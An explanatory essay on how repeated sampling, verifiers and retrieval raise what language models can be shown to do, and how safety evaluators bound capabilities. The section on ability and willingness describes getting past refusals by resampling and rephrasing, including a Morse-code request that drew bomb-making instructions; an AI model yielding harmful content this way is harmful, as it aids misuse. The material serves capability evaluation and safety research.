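# What search and retrieval add to language models, and how to bound it

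## What search and retrieval do to a trained language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets its weights, the internal numbers on which those probabilities depend. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole output y is the product of these, each conditional on the tokens before it:

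p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A sample is one output drawn at random from this distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can differ, one correct and the other wrong. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to generate text from a trained model, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) argue for drawing more than one sample because a user wants acceptable outputs, such as correct proofs, while the model only approximates the distribution of its training text. Many tests avoid randomness by running at temperature zero, where the program takes the most probable token at every step. This gives only one output per prompt, so a correct answer with a probability of 5% will usually not appear.

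Search is any procedure that generates several candidate outputs, or partial outputs, and chooses among them. One program in the survey by Welleck and colleagues prompts a model for five proofs of a theorem by contradiction and five by induction, then prompts the same model to pick the best of the ten. In that last step the model acts as a verifier, the general name for whatever accepts, rejects or scores a candidate; a proof checker or software tests can do the same job. Retrieval means fetching documents from a store or from the web and placing them in the model's context x, the text it conditions on. Changing x changes the probability of every output, whereas repeated sampling only draws more often from the same distribution.

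The literature uses "search-augmented" for both retrieval and search over outputs. *Search Arena* (2025), a dataset of conversations and preference votes, uses the term for models that can query the web. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for methods that keep a set of partial solutions and devote further computation to the promising ones. Here "search" always means search over outputs, and a model that queries a search engine is called a model with retrieval.

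Neither search nor retrieval changes a model's weights. Wei and colleagues point out that a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model durably, whereas a score in search guides the work on one problem and then has no further effect. (Developers can also train a model on the solutions that a search has found, but this produces a different model.) A test therefore measures a system rather than the weights alone. The system includes the model, the documents it can read, the scaffold (the program that manages its prompts, tools, memory and repeated calls), and the token budget (the maximum number of tokens the model may read and write on one attempt). A change in any of the other parts can change the score even when the model stays the same.

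### Both techniques on one bug

Suppose a model has to fix a program that prints a wrong total because it calls a little-used software library incorrectly. With only the bug report and the code in its context, the model has a probability p of 1% of writing a correct repair in each sample. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 10% for ten samples. The average of this chance over a set of tasks is called coverage, or pass@k. Now suppose the scaffold fetches the library's documentation page, which raises p to 30%. The chance that at least one of ten samples is correct rises to 97%. These numbers are invented, but retrieval and search interact this way in general, because retrieval raises p and search takes more samples at the higher p.

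Coverage measures only whether correct candidates exist, so they still have to be identified. Software repair suits search because tests can do much of the selection. In the repair system of *RGFL* (2026), the model proposes several patches, the scaffold runs the project's regression tests on each, and the system outputs the highest-ranked patch that passes. *RepoRepair* (2026), whose system also uses code documentation, extends this approach to faults that span several files. It tries the candidate patches singly and in every combination, or seven sets for three files. If none passes, the scaffold samples again at a higher temperature, stopping when the temperature reaches 0.9.

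Regression tests check that old behaviour has survived, so a patch can pass them without fixing the reported bug. Accepting such a patch is called a false accept. To catch it, the verifier needs a test that fails on the faulty code, and search can help produce that too. *SWE-Tester* (2026) draws 32 candidate tests for a reported bug, eight for each of four likely test files. It keeps the candidates that apply without introducing errors and contain at least one test that fails on the unrepaired code, then ranks them partly by their similarity to one another. Agreement among candidates is weaker evidence than a passing test, since samples from one model can share a mistake.

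The survey by Wei and colleagues finds tree search worthwhile mainly when its outputs can be checked. Where unit tests or numeric checkers exist, it reports typical gains of 10–40% over taking the most probable token at each step. The survey notes that the studies behind these figures account for computation in different ways, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gain.

### Three senses in which a capability can be new

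People may mean different things when they say that search or retrieval gave a model a "new" capability, and each meaning requires a different measurement.

In **amplified success**, the model already produces the complete correct output, but rarely. If it does so once in a hundred draws, 300 draws contain at least one success about 95% of the time. Repeated sampling makes the system more reliable, and for safety this can matter as much as any other kind of novelty, because a person who can test every attempt may need only one that works. Any claim of amplified success has to state the number of draws. Without it, even a program that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would count as able to repair software, though it would write any given 20-token patch only once in 10^100 attempts on average.

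**Composed result.** A single pass almost never produces the whole of a composed result, although the model can often manage each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five independent steps, each with a success rate of 0.3. The probability that all five succeed is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. If further training raises each step's success rate to 0.7, that probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 0.17.

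Search can get a similar effect from fixed weights if a verifier can judge the individual steps. With up to four draws per step and a verifier that makes no mistakes, the success rate rises from 30% to 76% for each step and to about 25% for the five-step chain. This takes at most twenty step-sized draws. If the same twenty draws were used for four complete chains, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 1%. For a chain of twenty steps, whole-chain sampling would need about 29 billion attempts on average, and step-by-step search about 67 step-sized draws.

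The model of independent steps has some experimental support in a controlled setting. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in four algebraic systems, then tested them on problems of two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the single-step success rates, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Steps in real tasks are not fully independent, because one bad early decision can spoil everything after it and a later check can sometimes undo an error.

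The experiment is part of a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers creates skills or only brings out latent ones. Wang and colleagues take the first view, and accordingly define a capability as absent when exhaustive sampling finds no solution. This definition depends on how many draws count as exhaustive. Their example of a large sample is 128 draws, and they treat the five-step chain as yielding no success in that many. Yet at a success rate of 0.0024, 128 draws would contain a success about 27% of the time, and about 1,230 draws would contain one 95% of the time. Their definition may suit a study of what training adds, but it is risky for a safety assessment because it would count as absent a result that a modest step-by-step search can reach.

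**Supplied information.** Sometimes the weights lack a fact that the task requires, such as the name of a function in a company's private code. Drawing more samples then mostly produces more guesses, while a document can supply the missing fact. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, measured this on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Their scaffold ranked the documentation pages by how well their words matched the task and put the top five into the prompt. Average pass rates rose by 83% to 220%, depending on the library. For the Ibis library, the average rose from 19% to 57%.

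These gains are close to a best case, because each documentation page contained the code example that the researchers had used to build the task. In a harder test on 133 functions, Chen and colleagues supplied the right page but with a different example. The strongest of the four models in the main comparison still improved from 56% to 83%. All four were small by the standards of early 2025, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's size.

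Documents give a model facts more readily than skill. In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models every documentation page that a task required, which removed retrieval errors. On one benchmark of code for private libraries, the share of tasks that the open model Qwen3-32B solved at the first attempt rose from 24.26% to 51.48%. On another, it rose only from 52.94% to 53.48%, partly because the tasks already contained strong hints for anyone with general experience of GPU programming. Many failures remained on both benchmarks. For example, one model that had the right pages tried to measure an array's length with a command that the library's arrays do not support.

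Worked examples do not fully close this gap either. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), a model given retrieved usage examples beat the unaided model on all 16 metrics, but a model trained on synthetic examples for the same library beat retrieval on all 16. So when a model fails with documents in its context, the information may still be useful, and training on it may still work.

Real systems mix the three. The scaffold that Li and colleagues propose runs the generated code, records what went wrong or right, and retrieves these notes for later tasks. It improved on ordinary retrieval by an average of 18.41 percentage points. Some of the information it used came from the documentation and some from its own trials, so to attribute such a gain, an evaluator has to switch the components off one at a time.

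### Ability and willingness

A capability is safety-relevant when its use could cause serious harm or weaken people's control over AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy. A capability's importance also depends on uplift, which is how much better people or systems do with the tool than with what they already had. A model that repeats a textbook may provide very little uplift.

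A model may be able to produce a harmful answer and still refuse. How often it complies is usually called its "willingness", which implies nothing about intentions. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of the answers separately, because each is misleading on its own. For example, a knowledge score overstates the risk if the model refuses reliably, while a high refusal rate understates it if the few answers the model does give are usable.

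Repeated sampling can also get past a model's refusals. If a model complies with a request in 2% of independent draws, a hundred draws have an 87% chance of including at least one compliant answer. Rephrasing the request can be more effective than repeating it. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after its release. Search can therefore raise both measured ability and compliance, and an evaluator who records only whether a harmful answer was obtained cannot tell which increased.

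To measure a model's ability, evaluators try to prevent refusals. This is part of elicitation, the effort to make a model show the most it can do. One developer promises in its safety framework to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to "overcome model refusals, and avoid underestimating model capabilities". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the developer only 50% on this criterion because the framework does not show that these efforts would match a potential attacker's. Matching an attacker's efforts is the right standard for a claim about misuse, because the result of a test with weak elicitation depends on how hard the tester tried.

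### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

A lower bound on a system's capability is a level it has demonstrably reached. One verified success establishes this bound for that system, provided the verifier did not accept a wrong answer and the answer was not already in the training data. It does not establish how often the system succeeds or how many resources a success requires.

An upper bound is a level that a system does not exceed under stated conditions, and failures alone do not establish one. The model may have refused, the scaffold may have fetched the wrong page, another sample might have been correct, or the run may have ended too early. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats capability as a curve over the token budget, and a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. No tested model finished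 AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million tokens, so the range would have looked out of reach under a smaller cap. How the budget is divided also matters, because one long attempt leaves room to notice and correct mistakes, while several short ones give more fresh starts. Failing under one arrangement does not show that the model would fail under the other.

If a model fails in all of 128 independent draws, a success rate above roughly 2.3% per draw is implausible for that task, prompt and scaffold. The result doesn't directly limit the success rate with a better prompt, a search over partial results or a document that the test left out. Evaluators who claim an upper bound therefore have to name the conditions it covers and give reasons to think that nobody will go beyond them. The *Singapore Consensus* judged in 2025 that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

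The measurements cover repeated sampling and selecting a correct answer, then search over partial results, long agent runs and retrieval, including retrieval of knowledge that developers kept out of training. The later parts cover how to calculate upper bounds from failures, convert gains into training compute (a unit used in a 2023 survey of post-training enhancements), and word claims that a capability is out of reach.

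## Measuring what repeated sampling adds

Repeated sampling is the simplest kind of search, because no attempt depends on the result of another. To measure the gain, an evaluator chooses tasks with a reliable check, draws n samples for each task and counts the c samples that are correct. For any k up to n, the estimate of pass@k for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Averaging these estimates over the tasks gives the coverage.

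Suppose that 2 of 20 samples are correct and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 15,504 possible groups of five samples, 8,568 contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45. Substituting the observed rate of 10% for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k would give only 0.41. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average, because an observed rate below the true one lowers the result more than an equal error upwards raises it. The counting method is unbiased if the samples are drawn independently.

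Drawing more samples per task (n) than the k of interest reduces the sampling noise in the coverage estimate. When n equals k, the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1, and a single lucky draw is enough to make it 1. Extra samples do not, however, reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With 128 tasks and coverage near 60%, the standard error from that source can be as large as four percentage points.

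The result also depends on conditions that are easy to leave out of a write-up. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that changing the token cap, the scorer or the rule for extracting the answer changes the success rate itself. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, give an example in which Qwen3-8B had to find the least odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. One sample reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens, and another reached a wrong one after 3,032. A third was still testing small primes when it hit the 4,096-token cap, so it counts as a failure only at that cap.

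### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) published the data that much of the later work on coverage relies on. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3 on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs and programming contests (CodeContests). Their fifth benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real software projects. They made 250 attempts per issue, each a whole session in which the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct navigated and edited the code through a scaffold.

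Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. At $0.0072 per attempt, 250 attempts cost about $1.80 per issue. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% and cost more than three times as much in total.

Some of the largest relative gains came from very small models. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The MATH figure may include lucky guesses, because the scorer checked only the final answer and the model had 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers and found more than 90% of it sound, but those answers came from the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On CodeContests, where guessing is harder, none of the eight Pythia models solved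 any problem in 10,000 attempts.

The SWE-bench family has since lost much of its standing. Its best-known member is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues screened by professional developers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had helped create Verified, stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them. Because of how the tasks were chosen, that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set. The audit also showed that leading models could reproduce solution details from a task's identifier alone. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) keeps Verified only as one of several "legacy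 anchors" to earlier work.

Contamination, where a model's training data includes the tasks or their solutions, distorts scores most on the harder tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the scores of the ten leading submissions to Verified without the tasks it classified as contaminated. Overall scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, but by more than 20% on issues in the one-to-four-hour difficulty band. The rise from 15.9% to 56% is therefore best read as a measure of how much repeated sampling added for one 2024 model, and is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

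### Why an average success rate misleads

Calculating coverage from a model's average success rate alone can greatly overestimate it, because problems vary in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this using the MATH samples from Brown and colleagues. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, but the measured success rates of the individual problems give 61%.

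The gap arises because 44 of the 128 problems are almost never solved, even in ten attempts. The other 84 make up 66% of the set, so coverage at ten attempts can hardly exceed 66%. Similarly, if one task has a success rate of 54% and another has a rate of zero, their average is 27%, but ten attempts will almost certainly solve the first and never solve the second, so coverage is 50%. Because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, Jensen's inequality implies that its average over unequal tasks is always below its value at the average rate.

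For reliability, the error is in the opposite direction. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined how often 16 models solved a coding problem on all five runs. Raising the average success rate to the fifth power underestimated this share by about 34 percentage points, because models solve easy tasks repeatedly. An evaluator therefore needs the spread of success rates as well as their mean to estimate either quantity.

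"Almost never" also has to be distinguished from "never". In the original data, coverage for the same model on the same MATH problems rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. With 10,000 samples, all but two of the 128 problems had at least one correct final answer, including nearly all of those that ten attempts would usually have left unsolved.

### Why coverage often follows a power law

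Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves fit the formula

log(coverage) ≈ −a × k^(−b)

with a and b positive constants for a given model and benchmark. When coverage is high, −log(coverage) is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of k. With b = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in samples halves it, say from 20% at 100 samples to 10% at 1,000.

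For a single task with success rate p, the chance of remaining unsolved after k draws is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p at 10%, it is 35% after ten draws and 0.003% after a hundred. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slower decline of the average across tasks to differences between them. Easy tasks are solved early, so after k draws the unsolved tasks are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. The average then falls at a rate that depends on how many tasks have success rates that low.

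Suppose that near zero the density of success rates over tasks is C × p^(b − 1). Since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p, the expected share of unsolved tasks at large k is

∫ e^(−kp) × C × p^(b − 1) dp ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. This is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density must have this form near zero.

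They tested this explanation on Pythia models solving MATH problems and on repeated attempts to make leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. In both cases, each individual task followed an exponential curve, while the average across tasks usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was the exception. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, had no group of very resistant prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The power law therefore depends on both the model and the set of tasks, and replacing the hardest tasks can change its exponent or eliminate it.

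### Forecasting coverage from few samples

The counting formula can't estimate coverage for k greater than n, but an evaluator may want to estimate coverage at 10,000 attempts after running only 50. A common method is to fit a line to the first part of the curve and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* because the points on the curve all come from the same samples and have unequal errors, which violates the assumptions of ordinary regression. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the later part. In their tests, extrapolated lines sometimes predicted coverage above 100%.

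Their alternative is to model the tasks. They assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a task with success rate p, the number of successes in n draws follows the binomial distribution, and the combination of the two is the beta-binomial. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The forecast then follows from a formula that *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) writes as a product:

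1 − pass@k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For large k, this shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same result, so the power law follows from the method. When α is small, many tasks have success rates near zero, and more samples improve results slowly.

The MATH figures above allow a rough trial. A beta distribution of per-problem success rates with α = 0.324 and β = 0.876 has a mean of 27% and gives a 61% chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples. The table extends this estimate to larger k, alongside estimates that assume all problems are equally difficult.

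| Samples per problem | All problems equally hard | Beta distribution | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 100% | 81% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 98% |

Here, a forecast based on two numbers from the start of the curve comes within three percentage points of the actual share of problems solved at 10,000 samples. The relative error is much larger for the share left unsolved, which was forecast at 4.3% but was actually 1.6%.

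Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. In the main comparison, each forecasting method used 10,000 samples per dataset, an average of 50 to 100 per problem, and its forecasts were compared with the true curve from the full record. The beta-binomial forecasts came closest across models and datasets. But they also used a different sampling plan, which sends each new draw to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. The researchers say they could not readily isolate this plan's contribution on the real data.

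A later comparison by Iyengar is less favourable to the beta-binomial. Starting from 32 samples per task and predicting up to 8,192, it found an average error of 3.3 percentage points for the beta-binomial and 2.6 for a power law. The choice of power law probably explains part of the disagreement. Kazdan and colleagues describe a straight line through log(coverage) against log(k), which can predict coverage above 100%, while Iyengar used the formula of Brown and colleagues, which levels off.

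Singh and Singh raise a more basic objection, which applies to every such forecast. With n samples per task, the counts determine coverage only up to k = n, however many tasks the evaluator adds. For example, if the evaluator draws one sample per task and 27% of the samples are correct, every task might have a 27% success rate, or 27% of the tasks might always succeed and the rest always fail. Both possibilities produce the same data, but coverage at ten samples would be 96% in the first case and 27% in the second.

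More samples per task narrow the range, but how much varies by case. Singh and Singh used the success rates in Brown and colleagues' data to calculate what 16 samples on each of an unlimited number of tasks would reveal about the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 samples. Across four cases, the highest share compatible with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, with the widest range for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH. A beta-binomial model gives a single value inside or near such a range only because of its assumptions.

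The assumption failed on GSM8K. After a standard correction for small counts, the beta-binomial understated the share of problems unsolved at 1,000 samples by a factor of at least 85. The absolute error was tiny, because that share was only about 0.2%, nearly all of it from one problem with 13 successes in 10,000 draws. An error that small can be ignored when estimating average performance. But a claim that a particular dangerous task will stay unsolved depends on the rare tasks left over after many samples, and the forecast is least reliable for those.

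### Tasks that no sample has solved

A beta distribution assigns no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so a forecast based on it climbs towards 100% as the number of samples, k, grows, whatever the data. This assumes that every unsolved task would be solved with enough samples. Even a thousand failures on a task can barely test that assumption, because they are almost as likely if the true rate is one in a million as if it is zero.

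In the CodeContests data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 problems. Singh and Singh compare two ways of treating these 87 problems. Assuming their success rate is zero leaves 71% of the benchmark unsolved at 1,000 samples. Adding half a success and half a failure to every problem's counts, the standard correction just mentioned, leaves 68%. The difference is much larger at 100,000 samples, where the first method still leaves all 87 problems (62% of the set) unsolved, while the second gives each of them a more than 99% chance of being solved. We can't tell from the 10,000 recorded attempts per problem which is closer to the truth.

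Models can predict coverage better if they allow for a separate group of impossible tasks. Iyengar treated 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as repeated attempts and predicted the coverage of the whole pool from a few of them. All 175 systems failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues. The beta distribution missed by 3.8 points on average because it allowed for too few unsolvable issues. A more flexible distribution, which could give some issues a zero chance of being solved, missed by 2.2. The better fit cannot show that a given issue is impossible. The attempts also came from different systems rather than from repeated sampling of one.

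Some unsolved tasks say little about the model anyway. The only GSM8K problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never "solved" in 10,000 attempts turned out to have a wrong answer in the answer key. A test that rejects correct patches has the same effect in software repair. Before treating a task with no successes as evidence of a limit, an evaluator should run a known correct solution through the scorer. (How to turn the remaining failures into an upper bound is a separate calculation, which a later section works through.)

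The forecasts also assume that attempts at a task are independent and have a fixed success rate. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which one attempt uses the results of another, such as repairing code after reading its error messages.

### Temperature and variety

Each curve so far applies to one configuration of the sampler, and the most important setting is temperature. At temperature T, the sampler raises each possible token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1 become 75% and 25% at T = 2, and about 99% and 1% at T = 0.5.

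Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects accuracy on individual questions. They drew about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four small open models and questions on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Nearly every question had a single best temperature. When the model answered a question correctly at temperature zero, its accuracy on that question fell steadily as temperature increased. On the other questions, accuracy rose from zero to a peak and then declined. The harder the questions, the less their useful temperature ranges overlapped.

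The best single temperature therefore depends on k. Easy questions dominate the score when k is one, but by a thousand samples only the hard questions can still affect it. Orly and colleagues calculated the best mixture of temperatures for each k and found that it beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of k. Most of this advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature for each k. An untuned spread of temperatures did slightly worse than a tuned one, so it is a sensible default when tuning is impractical.

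Published coverage curves often don't meet this standard. Brown and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for MATH and for CodeContests, where they followed earlier practice. For SWE-bench Lite, they tried four temperatures on 50 issues and chose 1.6. Those issues came from the test set, which may have slightly inflated the result. A curve measured without tuning the temperature is a valid lower bound on what the model could cover, but the best curve may be much higher.

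Raising the temperature can add only so much useful variety. On the programming benchmark HumanEval+, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that coverage at 100 samples peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6, then fell at higher temperatures as the model began to produce invalid code. Even at the peak, the correct programs were more alike in structure than those from a version of the model fine-tuned to give varied answers. The fine-tuned version's coverage was 5 points higher, although the margins of error overlapped. Those extra points come from fine-tuning, so they do not count as a gain from sampling, but they suggest that sampling had not reached everything the original model could be brought to do.

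The pass@k formula can still hold when a model's outputs vary little. If a model writes the same wrong program in 95 of 100 draws, the draws can still be independent, and the low success rate already reflects the repetition. The formula fails if attempts share a memory, or if a cache returns an old output in place of a new one, because the evaluator then has fewer independent draws than were counted.

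Changing the text that the model continues can also make its samples more varied. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compared higher temperatures with varying the opening of the answer, on two models of about half a billion and one billion parameters. Varying the opening gave better coverage at 8 to 32 samples and largely preserved the success rate of a single sample, which the higher temperatures noticeably reduced. Evidence from models this small may not carry over to large ones, but the method is easy enough to try. If the evaluator picks an opening at random for every draw, all the draws come from the same mixture and the counting formula still applies. The curve then describes that mixture of openings, so the evaluator has to report the mixture along with the temperature, the token cap and n.

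## Testing whether a correct answer can be picked out

A system that submits a single answer needs a correct candidate among its samples and a verifier that selects it. Coverage measures how often the samples include a correct candidate. Iyengar therefore writes the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects a correct one when it does. The second factor can be much smaller than the first. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines that gap as coverage minus the success rate after selection.

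### A formula for success with an imperfect verifier

Consider one task, one model and a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate. Three rates describe them:

- p, the solve rate, is the probability that a sample is correct.
- t, the true-accept rate, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate.
- f, the false-accept rate, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one.

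A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. Counting wrong samples that pass, the verifier accepts a sample with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The system draws N samples and submits one of the accepted samples at random. If the verifier accepts none, the attempt fails.

At least one candidate passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The submitted candidate is then correct with probability a/s, the share of accepted samples that are correct. Multiplying the two gives

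success after N samples = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a ceiling of a/s. Extra samples make it more likely that at least one candidate passes, but they don't change the share of passing candidates that are correct. Stopping at the first accepted candidate gives the same success rate with fewer samples.

A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02 accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If 5% of the candidate answers are correct (p = 0.05), then 4.5% of all candidates are both correct and accepted (a = 0.045) and 6.4% are accepted in total (s = 0.064), so the ceiling, a/s, is about 70%. If only 0.1% are correct (p = 0.001), then a = 0.0009 and s is about 0.0209, so the ceiling is about 4%.

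| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Success, p = 0.05 | Coverage, p = 0.001 | Success, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% | 10% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 70% | 63% | 4.3% |

The odds that an accepted candidate is correct equal the odds for a random sample multiplied by t/f, which is 45 here. This raises the odds from 1:19 to more than 2:1 on the easier task, but only from 1:999 to about 1:22 on the harder one. A ceiling of 90% on the harder task would require a false-accept rate of about one in 10,000.

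With f = 0, the ceiling is 100% for any p above zero. The harder task would then need about 3,330 samples for a 95% chance of success. When f = 0, rejecting correct candidates only raises the number of samples needed, so false accepts are the more serious error.

A test with few samples can easily miss the ceiling. Iyengar proves that false accepts reduce success by at most N × f, so at five samples the verifier above lowers success by no more than ten percentage points. The loss appears with more samples, and mostly on hard tasks. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-checked answers that an automatic verifier had passed, and the share of false accepts rose with the number of attempts needed to get a pass. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 19% of the passing answers are wrong when one sample in 20 passes, and about 80% are wrong when one in 80 passes.

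Like the coverage formula, this one assumes independent samples and must be applied to each task before averaging the results. The verifier's error rates can also differ between tasks. When Iyengar used average judge error rates for a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the formula predicted a 10-point gain from extra judging at 64 samples, but the actual gain was 4.8 points.

### Majority votes and unit tests

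A system can choose an answer without a separate verifier by submitting the final answer that occurs most often among its samples. On the MATH samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Iyengar found that the accuracy of this majority vote stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. The vote finds the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. If 30% of the samples give the correct answer and 40% agree on the same wrong one, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

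Unit tests can identify a correct program even when correct programs are rare, but they check only some inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of this limitation on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. One incorrect program converted decimal numbers to integers but passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

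Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some of these models, even unlimited samples checked with those tests could not have matched the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The models are now old, but the limit follows from false accepts (wrong programs that pass the tests) and would apply to any model with the same rates.

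Iyengar reports replicating the link between capability and false positives, but measured the share of wrong programs that pass, f, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, 1 − a/s. The latter falls as models improve, while f rises with capability on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar reused the HumanEval and MBPP samples from the earlier study, so those results are a reanalysis, but found the same ordering on CodeContests after running 80,403 programs from another source.

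Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the weaker model solves 10% of tasks and the stronger one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With the two values of f above, about 12% of the weaker model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the stronger model's. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them pass the tests. An evaluator therefore has to measure f again whenever the generator changes.

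### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use other models as judges where no test exists. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, each marked by eight model judges, and found that a third were accepted by at least six of the eight. On average, the judges accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If they had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more.

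Asking more judges raises the ceiling only if it increases t/f. On MATH-500, replacing one judgement with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Because t/f fell slightly, the extra judging did not help. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%, which produced the 4.8-point gain mentioned earlier.

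A standard approximation converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to judges that chose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models had r = 0.21, making them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than five.

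Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on one dataset, with an error correlation of 0.56, so the effective number of independent judges was about 1.4. Their majority vote was still correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied panel of eleven that included weaker models. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, so it cannot by itself show which panel is more accurate.

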